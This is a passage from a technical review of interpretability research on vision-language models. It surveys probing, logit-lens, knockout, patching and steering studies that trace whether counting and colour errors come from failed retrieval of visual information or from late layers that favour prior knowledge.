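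These gaps don't distinguish readout failure from late-layer suppression. A probe after the last layer could still detect the information about the left lamp even if "left" had led in the middle layers and the last layers had then favoured "right". The size of a gap also depends on the prompt. Qwen3-VL answered every indicator question correctly when the prompt listed the options. When the prompt omitted them and the researchers compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", its accuracy was 52%.

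Part of the gap may come from how the output layer divides probability among similar words. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a second classifier on the logits of a small number of vocabulary items. In some cases it nearly closed the gap by using items such as "tw", a fragment of "two". If several fragments and variants share the probability of the right answer, a wrong word can get the highest probability. This didn't explain the indicator errors in InternVL3.5.

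### What remains of retrieval failure

The Go board results do not rule out middle-layer retrieval failure in Qwen3-VL, because those probes did not read the answer position. The other two counting results are evidence against it as a general explanation. With a few plain shapes or a row of barrels, information about the count usually reaches the answer position, and many of the errors must happen after that.

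A five-legged dog is a harder case. El-Shangiti and colleagues use shapes of a fixed size, so more shapes cover more of the white background. A probe could partly be measuring how full the picture is, even if the model hasn't picked out the individual objects. A fifth leg hardly changes how much of the picture the dog fills. Unlike the shapes and barrels, it also contradicts a strong prior, that dogs have four legs.

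The results for pedestrians, who can overlap, already look different from those for barrels, which stand side by side. In Ovis2.5 the pedestrian probe was only 2.4 points more accurate than the model's answers, so for many of the model's errors there is no sign that the correct count had arrived. To settle the question for altered images, researchers would need to train a probe at the answer position on pictures like those in CounterCount and test it on cases the model answers incorrectly.

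### Colour, material and shape

For salient features, the most detailed evidence comes from the image tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a model answered wrongly although its image tokens held the right information. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 6,074 photographs, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", by choosing from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

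At every layer of the language model, the VELens probe applies the logit lens to each image token inside a box around the object and checks how the correct word ranks against its alternatives. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.8. VELens averages the scores over the box to get one number per layer, and a small classifier combines these numbers to decide whether there is evidence for "red".

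Using ranks helps because the order of the colour words may be informative in a middle layer even when all their probabilities are tiny. VELens distinguished present colours from absent ones with an AUROC of 0.97 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 for a method based on the highest probability. VELens did worse on shape, at 0.91 and 0.87. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small patch of a table can reveal its colour and material, while its shape depends on the whole outline. This supports the idea that some properties are easier to recover because many image tokens carry them.

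The method requires evidence for the traffic light as well as its colour, because evidence for the colour isn't enough if the model hasn't found the object. The version that worked best measures attention from the object's name in the question to the box. This part of the test therefore uses the question's positions, while the part that checks for "red" uses only image tokens.

Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be mistaken, the paper also derives a lower bound on the true share, $\mu$:

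$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%. The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when the researchers add moderate noise to the object. The published figures imply that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the noisy cases. So at most 15.6/69, or 22.5%, of the errors lack the evidence, and at least 77.5% contain it. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

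This assumption may fail for objects with a usual colour. The image tokens of a fire hydrant might favour "red" because the word often goes with hydrants, even if the tokens had lost the actual colour. Noise makes the hydrant harder to recognise, so it would remove this false evidence too and make the bound look more reliable than it is. Objects in unusual colours would be a stronger test.

Even if the bounds hold, they don't show that late layers suppress colours. The "red" in the image tokens may never have reached the answer position, which would be a retrieval failure for a salient feature. Veikherman and colleagues call any such error a failure to use visual information, which covers both explanations.

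They also tested whether the models could use the evidence if attention to it was increased. In every layer, they added 2 to the attention scores from the question to the object's image tokens, which multiplies the weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong.

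The difference between 25.2% and 12% is good evidence that the probe identifies something the models can use. But three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so weak attention to the object is at most part of the cause. The change applied to every layer, so the result can't show whether it repaired a weak transfer in the middle layers or made the colour signal strong enough to outweigh a late shift towards another answer.

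VELens can't yet measure the same thing for counts. It checks whether particular words have support inside one region, whereas counting requires separating objects and adding them up without counting any twice. The bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% therefore apply only to colour, material and shape.

### Information lost along the way

Under the same bounds, the encoder may have lost the evidence in up to 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's. Such losses are clearest for distant objects. In the driving scenes, probes on the encoder detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50. At 30 metres the pedestrian measured only 49×92 pixels in a 1920×1080 picture. The language model recovered part of the difference in its middle layers, perhaps because it could use the question, but distant objects remained harder to detect.

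Counts also became easier to decode in the middle layers. In Ovis2.5, at 10 metres, probe accuracy for pedestrians rose from 67.6% at layer 12 of 28 to 87.8% at layer 16, on a scale where 0% is chance. The rise may reflect information about the count reaching the answer position, but the probe combined the average of the image tokens with the vector at that position, so it can't show which of the two improved.

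Information about movement direction seems to be lost at least partly inside the language model. In Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, probes on the encoder decoded a nearby bicycle's direction well, but probes at the answer position were only 84% and 75% accurate, where chance is 50%. The models' answers were no better than chance. Some of the information apparently didn't reach the answer position, as retrieval failure predicts, and the models didn't use what did reach it. For pedestrians, the information had already weakened in the later layers of the encoder.

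Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found that probes for object counts became less accurate inside the language model. They probed the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, averaging the vectors over all tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with one to four objects, probe accuracy was 93% at the encoder, 94% at the projector and 81% at the language model's output. The model's own answers were also 81% correct. For BLIP-2, an older model not trained on instructions, accuracy fell from 95.3% at the projector to 26% at the language model's output, which is about chance.

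This result is hard to compare with those from probes at the answer position because it uses an average over positions. A count may disappear from the average because the language model lost it, or because the model moved it to one position among hundreds. LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore have the count at the answer position even though the count was decoded less often from the average.

Probe accuracy drops more for dog breeds than for counts. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, breed accuracy fell from 88.7% at the projector to 25.9% at the language model's output, and the model named the correct breed 19.9% of the time. A dog's breed is visible across much of its body, so this loss doesn't fit a simple division between salient features and counts. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of training examples, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

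Averaging can also make an encoder look worse than it is, because an average over the whole picture discards most information about where things are. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors this way, they could hardly tell which indicator was on. When they averaged the left and right sides separately, the probe for Ovis2.5 reached about 85% at 5 metres, again with 0% as chance, so the vectors did contain the information. Averaging could also explain why Chandhok and colleagues found that probes on the encoder and projector did poorly on how objects are arranged, a result from which they concluded that better encoders are needed.

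### Why decodable information may not be used

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, especially if it is a complex network with many training examples. One control, used by Chandhok and colleagues, is to shuffle the labels so that each picture has a random count. A probe that still scores well must be memorising pictures. But shuffling doesn't rule out shortcuts. If pictures with more objects are also fuller, a probe could predict the count from how full the picture is. Shuffled labels match neither the number of objects nor the fullness, so a probe trained on them will fail whichever one the original probe used.

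Testing a probe on data unlike its training data is more demanding. The Go stone probe worked on boards with far more stones than the boards it was trained on, so it can't have memorised typical boards. Theodoridis and colleagues tested their simulator-trained probes on real street photographs. The probes correctly classified whether a pedestrian was present in 82–98% of cases, depending on the model. They were 62–90% accurate on the number of pedestrians, but that test used only 52 photographs.

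Error probes are especially prone to shortcuts. El-Shangiti and colleagues found that they did well even on the encoder's vectors, before the model had begun to form an answer. They suspect that the probes recognised crowded pictures, on which the models make more mistakes. A high F1 score can also make a probe look better than it is. At the answer position of InternVL2-1B, error probes exceeded 90% on F1, but the model was wrong 70–76% of the time. If F1 is calculated for errors, predicting an error for every picture would score 82–86%.

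A probe that passes all these controls still can't show that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention. Pang and colleagues hid the image tokens of a few stones from the toy model's attention. With up to three stones hidden, the model's count fell by exactly the number hidden almost every time. With five hidden, it fell by exactly five in roughly three quarters of cases. The toy model therefore used these tokens, at least within the range where it could count.

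Theodoridis and colleagues added their probes' directions to the running vectors while models described a scene. In at least 94% of usable cases, a model that had mentioned a pedestrian stopped doing so at one of five steering strengths. Changing one barrel to two in the description worked less often, in 43–71% of cases for five of the six models. The sixth, DriveFusionQA, had extra training on driving scenes. A probe at its answer position identified the number of pedestrians 82% of the time, but steering changed the number in only 3 of 38 descriptions. The extra training may have weakened the link between the count and the model's words. However, the researchers didn't search extensively for the best layer to steer, and this model often gave stock replies such as "The car is driving forward slowly".

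## Blocking and swapping signals to trace how counts reach the answer

Attention knockout and activation patching can help show which positions supply the count to the answer position and whether the answer depends on that count. Researchers have mostly applied them to questions that models answer correctly, so the results are better evidence of how the count normally reaches the answer than of how that process fails. They are still useful for studying middle-layer retrieval failure, which is a breakdown somewhere in that process.

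### Where visual detail enters the text

The idea that middle layers move object detail out of the image tokens comes largely from two knockout studies. Kaduri and colleagues had the 80-layer InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs, then blocked attention to the image tokens in different ways. A second language model listed the objects in each description, and an F1 score measured how well the lists from the original and altered descriptions matched.

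The words of the request, "describe the image", held a rough summary of the picture. When the reply's words couldn't attend to the image tokens, the model still named the main objects, with an F1 score of 0.4, but lost details such as a bagel, a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste. The score was zero when the request's words couldn't attend to the image tokens. Access to the picture only in layers 20–40, from a quarter to half of the model's depth, gave a score of 0.75 to 0.81, about the most that this noisy measure allows.

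Kaduri and colleagues also tested yes/no questions about counts. The model first processed each picture with the general request, then answered using only the stored vectors the researchers left available. It was right 46.7% of the time with the request's words alone (guessing would give 50%), 56.7% with only the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, and 78.3% with both. With the whole picture, it was right 81.7% of the time. These scores are all multiples of 1/60, so the test probably had only 60 questions. The results still suggest that the summary doesn't include counts and that the model has to go back to the image tokens for them.

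Zhang and colleagues used questions about photographs that LLaVA models answered correctly, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, preventing the question's words from attending to the picture lowered the probability by about 60% in layers 0–4. A second drop, of about 21% for four of the six question types, came around layer 10.

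The first drop came mainly from blocking parts of the picture that the question didn't mention, and the second from blocking the objects it did mention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about the whole scene moves into the question's words first, followed by information about the relevant objects. In the middle layers, this information moves from those words to the answer position. Preventing the answer position from attending directly to the picture had little effect.

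*Process-then-Retrieve* places the transfer later. It reports that the early layers of PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL mostly process text and leave the visual information almost unchanged. Strong attention to the picture and alignment between the picture and text vectors appear only in the final layers. The paper argues that this order helps language priors override conflicting visual evidence.

Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' attention study, the layers that best located the relevant region were mostly in the last third of the Qwen models but in or near the middle third of the LLaVA models. The studies also use different measures, and picture and text vectors could become similar long after the first transfer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) patched spatial information into ten models and found that it affected the answer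 only from the middle layers onward.

In some models, the layers that normally carry a detail to the answer position extend into the last third of the model's layers. An error that arises at layer 20 of 28 could therefore be a failure to retrieve the count, even though the layer is late.

### Directly or through the question's words

Visual information can reach the answer position directly from the image tokens or pass through the words of the question first. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-4B uses both routes. They paired pictures that call for different answers to the same question, then ran the model on one picture while replacing the vectors of the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run on the other. The answer position could then draw on image tokens from one picture and question-word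 vectors from the other, so the answer showed which source the model relied on.

| Task | Answers following the text, plain shapes | Answers following the text, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Position of an object in the picture | 0% | 90% |

The last row is the most relevant to counting. The model takes the direct route for shapes and the indirect route for photographs, even though the task is the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene may require the model to find the object before it can locate it. Counting a dog's legs could require a similar extra step, unlike counting dots on a white background.

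To see where the transfer happens, they also replaced vectors in one layer at a time and calculated

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{other}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the correct answer for the other picture. A score of 1 means the patch makes this answer as probable as it is when the model sees the other picture, and 0 means the patch has no effect. For questions about relative positions, patching the image tokens stopped having an effect after the intermediate layers, and patching the text began to have one. When the model had to name objects without answer options, patching the text had no effect in any layer.

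The prompt's wording can change the route. When the prompt listed possible answers, the model relied much more on the text to name objects. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) likewise found that in questions about videos, visual information enters mainly at the words of the answer options. Listing the options may have affected the results of Zhang and colleagues, because three of their six question types name both options. They noticed some direct flow for only one type, which asks open questions, such as which part of the image a dog is in.

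Knockouts can also make the model change routes. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model switched to the text and still answered well. So a knockout that has little effect doesn't show that the model normally ignores the blocked route. Patching is less prone to this problem when the replacement vectors come from a normal run on a similar picture, because every connection stays open.

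### How a dot count moves through the layers

None of the three tasks that Salazar and colleagues studied involves counting. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed patching study of counts. It used 100 pairs of pictures of black dots, such as one with three dots and one with five in an otherwise unchanged layout. The study tested the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which counted up to ten such dots correctly 76% of the time.

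For each layer, Che and colleagues copied the vectors of one group of positions from the five-dot run into the three-dot run and checked whether the answer changed from "three" to "five". Before layer 15, copying the image tokens' vectors changed the answer at a high and steady rate. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, and copying the answer position's vector began to change the answer instead, most strongly at layer 23. Copying the vectors of the question's words had almost no effect in any layer.

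The count therefore seems to pass directly from the image tokens to the answer position, mostly in layers 15–22, which run from the middle third of the model into the last third. The start of the transfer is more informative than the peak, because a patch near the end of the model includes the results of all earlier layers. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern.

The logit lens detects the count later than patching does. Patching shows that the vector at the answer position can already determine the answer in layers 23–26, but the model's output layer would not choose the correct number until layers 27 and 28. Even when the model counts dots correctly, the correct number may therefore not rank first early enough for the late layers to suppress it.

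The late layers could still cause a wrong count. Suppose information about five legs reaches the answer position by layer 23, but the last layers then raise the score of "four" before "five" ranks first. The logit lens would show that "five" never ranked first, just as it would if the model had never retrieved the fifth leg.

Ranking first among all words is also a stricter test than ranking above one rival. In layer 23, "five" might be the ninth most probable word and "four" the twelfth. "Five" would then already be ahead of "four", which is the comparison that matters. Che and colleagues plot the rank of the correct number but don't compare it with that of its closest competitor.

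They also patched individual attention heads. Only 43 of the 784 heads had more than a small effect on the answer. Some of these, mainly in layers 18–24, attend strongly to the image tokens and appear to transfer the count. The head with the largest effect is in layer 26 and directs 3% of its attention to the image. When they translated its output into words, the correct count ranked first 55% of the time. Heads like this seem to convert information already transferred from the image into a number word, so a fault in them could cause a readout failure.

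Counting and colour recognition seem to depend on different heads. Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and listed the 20 heads whose replacement hurt performance most on each task. Counting shared more than a third of its heads with tasks that require reasoning, such as mathematics with pictures, whereas the list for colour overlapped very little with the others. Counting could therefore fail in places where colour recognition doesn't, but the overlap doesn't show where either fails.

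### Running counts in the image tokens

If the count comes straight from the image tokens, those tokens may already contain the total, or the answer position may add up the objects as it attends to them. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, provide evidence that the image tokens contain at least part of the total. They found the logit lens too noisy for reading digits, so they developed CountScope, which copies a vector from one run into a simple prompt with a placeholder object and a question about how many there are. If the model answers "four", the copied vector presumably carried a count of four.

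To measure the effect of a swap, Hasani and colleagues averaged the rise in the probability of the expected number and the fall in the probability of the original answer:

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P^{*}(\tilde{r}) - P(\tilde{r})\big) + \big(P(r') - P^{*}(r')\big)\Big]$$

$P$ and $P^{*}$ are the probabilities before and after the swap, $\tilde{r}$ is the number the researchers expect and $r'$ is the original answer. For example, suppose they replace the image tokens of a three-object picture with those of a seven-object picture. If the probability of "seven" rises from 0.01 to 0.60 and that of "three" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is (0.59 + 0.55)/2, or 0.57. Swapping image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL also gave an average score of 0.57. Swapping the question's words gave 0.03, which is consistent with Che and colleagues' conclusion that those words carry little of the count.

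In a text list such as "apple, apple, apple", each item carries its own position, so the last one holds the total. This pattern is weaker in pictures. The last object in reading order, usually near the lower right, most often carries the total, but nearby objects can too. In pictures with only a few patches, the objects and the background were about equally informative. In the largest pictures, however, CountScope gave the correct number an average probability of 0.61 from background patches and 0.42 from objects.

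This finding suggests that a model might attend to the background because part of the count is there, whereas Le and colleagues took that attention as a sign that models fail to pick out the shapes they are counting. Knockouts restricted to a box around the objects could miss the part of the count in the background. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found more generally that the image tokens with the most effect on an answer often lie outside the target object.

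To test the idea of a running count, Hasani and colleagues took the vectors of the last two objects in one picture and put them in place of the first two in another. If the first picture has five objects and the second has four, a running count should continue from five and end at 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. The swap had a partial effect, moving the answer towards this number with a score of about 0.42.

They also swapped only the last object. When the replacement came from a picture with more objects, the answer tended towards that picture's total. When it came from a picture with fewer, the answer tended to fall by one, as it would if the model used the second-to-last object instead. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. The model appears to use the highest running count available rather than always using the last object's count.

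Restoring an internal signal can change a model's count without making it correct. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image-only transformers that count objects. Removing two squares from a picture of a rectangle and two squares changed the answer from three to one. Restoring the rectangle's vector from the original picture in the middle layers raised the answer to two but never to three. The vector evidently contained some information about the missing squares, but not the exact total. The pattern was similar across 20 pairs of pictures.

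Larger running counts form in later layers. Hasani and colleagues could read the count of one around layer 5, but could read nine only by about layer 16. In the dot experiments, the answer position began to take the count from the image tokens around layer 15. Both sets of experiments used Qwen2.5-VL models, though with different pictures. If both timings hold for the same pictures, a large count might still be forming when the answer position starts to retrieve it. The resulting retrieval failure would affect images with 18 objects more than images with five.

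The results for shapes and dots might not apply to counting the legs of a five-legged dog. CountScope used separate shapes that each filled one patch, which are obvious things to count. A model would be less likely to keep a running count of legs before it has read the question.

Putting the question before the image changes what the image tokens contain. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B questions such as "How many green shapes are there?" before showing the picture. The image tokens of the relevant objects then shared a signal that marked them as relevant. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing this signal from the only green shape or adding it to a shape of another colour changed the count from one to zero or two, respectively, in about 60% of cases. The image tokens therefore carry out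 part of the processing that would otherwise happen at later positions.

### Removing a shape from the picture

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025), a student project, tested Qwen3-VL-4B on pictures redrawn with one shape removed, or with one relation removed, such as the arrow between two shapes. It reports that this "masking" cut counting accuracy from 96.7% to 74.1%, while accuracy on colours barely changed, from 96.8% to 97.4%. The result seems to show counts failing separately from colours, but it doesn't trace how counts reach the answer, because the researchers changed the pictures and didn't block anything inside the model.

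Removing a shape always changes the correct count, but it changes the answer to "Does this image have a green shape?" only if that shape was the only green one. The colour score should therefore stay steady whether colours and counts take the same route or different ones.

The loss of 22.6 points is still surprising, since the original pictures had only two to five shapes and the redrawn ones should be no harder to count. Geetha and colleagues attribute it to biases that interfere with perception when pictures differ from what the model expects. They don't report which wrong numbers the model gave. If most wrong answers were one too high, the gap left by the missing shape might be the cause, while errors in both directions would suggest ordinary miscounting.

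### Comparing correct and wrong answers

Locating the failure requires comparing cases where the model succeeds with cases where it fails, because knowing the route a count normally takes doesn't show that failures happen along it. The model could retrieve the right count in layers 15–22 every time and lose it afterwards, or it could never receive the right count from the encoder.

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (*How Do VLMs Fail?*, 2026) make this comparison, though not for counts. They tested the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 3,500 questions about photographs, divided equally among seven operations such as finding an object, naming its attribute or relating it to another object. Boxes marked the objects that mattered for each answer. One layer at a time, the researchers either replaced the vectors of the image tokens in the boxes with an average image vector or prevented the answer position from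 attending to those tokens. They then measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell.

When the task was to find an object, replacing the object's vectors lowered the log-probability by at most 0.98 on average when the model had been right, and by 0.49 when it had been wrong. A drop of 0.98 cuts the probability by about 62%. Blocking direct attention to the object lowered the log-probability by only 0.07 and 0.10, which cuts the probability by 7% and 10%. For questions about an attribute, such as the colour of a cart, blocking had a larger effect, lowering the log-probability by 0.22 to 0.23, but the drop was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

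The two interventions differ greatly in strength, so the small effects of blocking attention don't show that direct attention is unimportant. Replacing an object's vectors at layer 10 removes much of its information from all the layers that follow, but if attention is only blocked at layer 10, the answer position can still attend to the object at layer 11. The information may also have moved to the question's words earlier, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues left these other paths open to measure each layer separately.

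For dots and simple shapes, the patching results make it unlikely that counts reach the answer through the question's words. If blocking one layer had little effect on such a count, it would more likely be because other layers made up for it. For legs and wheels in photographs, the route through the words remains a serious possibility, because Salazar and colleagues found that the same task can take different routes in shapes and photographs. A better test would block the direct path in all of layers 15–22, then the path through the words, then both. It should also include patching, because knockouts can make the model switch routes.

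Gupta and colleagues found one exception in the late layers. For questions that relate one object to another, blocking direct attention to the object had a larger effect on questions the model got wrong (0.30) than on those it got right (0.16), especially around layer 33. By their own measure, blocking it lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the object apparently supported that answer even when the model got the question wrong, but not strongly enough. This contradicts their conclusion that access to the object harms the model's reasoning.

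The difference between right and wrong answers may also come from measuring the effect in log-probability. Suppose blocking attention always lowers the correct answer's logit by 1 relative to its competitors. If that answer starts at a probability of 0.95, its log-probability falls by 0.08. If it starts at 0.20, as it might when the model is wrong, its log-probability falls by 0.87. The same drop in logit thus looks about ten times as large in the second case. This weakens the result for relations but strengthens the one for finding objects, where log-probability fell more when the model was right.

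The studies that involve counting don't make the comparison that Gupta and colleagues do:

| Study | Intervention | Counting | Compares failures with successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaduri and colleagues | Knockout | Some yes/no questions | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Knockout | None | No, correct answers only |
| Salazar and colleagues | Patching and knockout | None | No, correct answers only |
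| Che and colleagues | Patching | Dots | No |
| Hasani and colleagues | Patching | Shapes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Steering | Shapes | No, correct answers only |
| Gupta and colleagues | Replacement and knockout | None | Yes |

The closest comparison for counts is between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B counted dots correctly only 24% of the time, and it was also the only model in which Che and colleagues saw no transfer to the last prompt position. They suggest that training left this route underdeveloped, which would be a general retrieval failure. But LLaVA-1.5 also has a different encoder and language model from the others. Its first output token may also not be the digit, in which case the count wouldn't be needed until the next position.

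A more direct test would patch between two runs on the same picture of a five-legged dog, one with a wording of the question that the model answers correctly and one with a wording it gets wrong. The researcher would copy the answer position's vector at the end of the transfer, around layer 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the failed run into the successful one. If the model still answered "five", the copied vector probably contained the count, and the failure happened later. To confirm this, the researcher would also have to stop later layers from retrieving the count again.

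If the model answered "four", the count might be missing from the copied vector, or it might be there in a form that the last layers suppress or misread. A probe trained on answer-position vectors from other pictures could help separate these cases. Lietzow and colleagues already use a fixed picture with two questions to study conflicts over colour, so the method would need only suitable counting questions.

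## Blocking and swapping signals when picture and prior knowledge conflict

If the logit lens shows "yellow" overtaking "blue" in the last layers, those layers may have caused the wrong answer, or they may only be where an earlier decision becomes readable. Interventions can help distinguish the two. If certain late components cause the error, switching them off should bring "blue" back. Most published experiments are about colour, where the picture is harder to override than the late-suppression account implies.

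### Blue strawberries and giant flies

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, created Visual CounterFact, the set of altered pictures that many of these experiments use. For colour, they shifted the hue inside the outlines of objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries, without changing texture or shading. For size, they paired objects that differ in size by at least a factor of ten and reversed their relative sizes, so that a fly appears bigger than a strawberry. The set contains 575 altered pictures for colour and 877 for size, each with an ordinary counterpart.

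Each picture comes with two questions, one about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table shows accuracy for two of the three models tested.

| Model | Task | "This", ordinary | "This", altered | "Most", ordinary | "Most", altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | Colour | 82% | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Next | Size | 90% | 82% | 90% | 32% |
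| Qwen2-VL | Colour | 85% | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Qwen2-VL | Size | 98% | 94% | 97% | 23% |

When the question was about "this" object, recolouring it lowered the three models' accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements about shade, such as gold instead of orange. Calling a blue banana yellow is therefore an uncommon error. The models far more often make the opposite error, answering "blue" when shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are.

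This second error can look like late-layer suppression on the logit lens. In LLaVA-Next, the probability of "red" rises in the middle and late layers, and "blue" overtakes it in the last ones. Here the prior ("red") is correct and the picture overrides it, so a late reversal alone doesn't show that a prior has taken over. The pattern also varies between models: one colour overtook the other at some point on 58% of the pictures in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

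Golovanevsky and colleagues then tried to change which source the model followed. They ran each altered picture with both questions and averaged the difference between the vectors at the answer position:

$$S^{\ell} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\ell,\text{this}} - h_i^{\ell,\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of pictures and $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at the feedforward block of layer $\ell$. Adding $S^{\ell}$ steers the model towards the picture, and subtracting it steers towards the prior. Among inputs the model originally got wrong, steering towards the picture succeeded for 90–94% of colours and 67–86% of sizes. Steering towards the prior succeeded for 46–57% of colours and 28–52% of sizes.

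Colour and size thus respond in the same direction, but size responds less well. In LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL, steering towards the picture also took eight or nine layers for size, compared with four for colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that size is harder because the model has to find two objects and compare them.

The steering vector is an average over many pictures, so it can't contain the colour of a particular strawberry. When adding it makes the model answer "blue", the model must have got the colour from the picture. But this doesn't prove that late layers had been suppressing "blue". Steering also made the answer position attend much more to the image tokens, so later layers may have read the colour from them again.

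### The heads that supply the usual colour

Steering affects everything in the layers that follow, so it can't identify the components responsible. Lietzow and colleagues looked for them with the "here" and "usually" questions on 467 recoloured pictures. All five models answered most "here" questions correctly, but they answered only 18–56% of the "usually" questions correctly when the picture was recoloured. The analysis of each model includes only the pictures for which that model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 pictures.

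They patched the answer position in both directions. If a vector from the "here" run carries the picture's answer, copying it into the "usually" run should change "red" to "blue". The opposite copy should change "blue" to "red". To measure partial effects, they took the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the colour in the picture, $\Delta$, and calculated

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

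The source run supplies the vector, and the target run receives it. As in Salazar and colleagues' restoration score, 1 means a full effect and 0 means none.

Patching the whole running vector showed that the choice forms over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52–76% of the way through the model. Patching one attention head at a time identified the few heads with large effects. "Promoting" heads move the answer towards the source run in both patching directions, while "suppressing" heads oppose whichever answer the patch brings in and don't specifically suppress the picture. Together, the two groups make up 2.5–4.8% of a model's heads.

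The table gives the first layer at which patching changed at least half of the answers in each direction. The last two columns show how many answers changed when Lietzow and colleagues set the output of all promoting heads to zero.

| Model | Layers | Change to picture's colour | Change to usual colour | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
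| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | Layer 12 | Layer 31 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26 | Layer 13 | Layer 25 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 42 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly reported the colour in the picture even when the question asked for the usual one. Removing the suppressing heads had much less effect, changing at most 19.2% of "usually" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model follows the picture by default and that a small group of heads has to add prior knowledge.

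The effect of a single head varies between models. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any one head changed no more than 9.4%, so the effect depends on many heads acting together.

Some of the later heads write a colour word directly into the running vector. The earlier heads rarely do this and seem to control which information reaches the answer position. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the identified heads attend less to the image when the question asks for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, their attention barely changes, although removing them has just as large an effect, so an attention map would not show their role.

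Feedforward blocks matter less consistently across models. Removing the promoting blocks changed 74.0% of "usually" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 28.8% in the 7B version. The other three models had no such blocks. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that these blocks amplify a prior that the heads have already selected.

The same heads also matter for conflicts that don't involve colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on 42 items based on WHOOPS!, a collection of synthetic pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand. The items came from a selection that Ortu, Jin and colleagues made for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, which also traced the conflict to a small set of attention heads. The new search found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Removing the promoting heads it found changed 38–59% of answers based on prior knowledge and 4–14% of answers based on the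 picture.

Each model gave two different answers to only 17 to 33 of these items, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT. Still, finding the same heads on new pictures is good evidence that these heads do more than produce colour words. The items cover odd shapes, settings and uses of objects, but not unusual counts.

### What a default towards the picture changes

These results suggest a possible mechanism for late-layer suppression. The heads that supply "red" when a user asks about strawberries in general might also become active when the question is about the blue strawberry in the picture. The error would then come from a useful process operating at the wrong time, and removing the promoting heads should restore "blue". Lietzow and colleagues didn't test this, because they excluded every picture for which the model got the "here" question wrong. Their experiment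 shows that late heads can make the model answer from prior knowledge instead of the picture, but it doesn't show that these heads cause the banana error.

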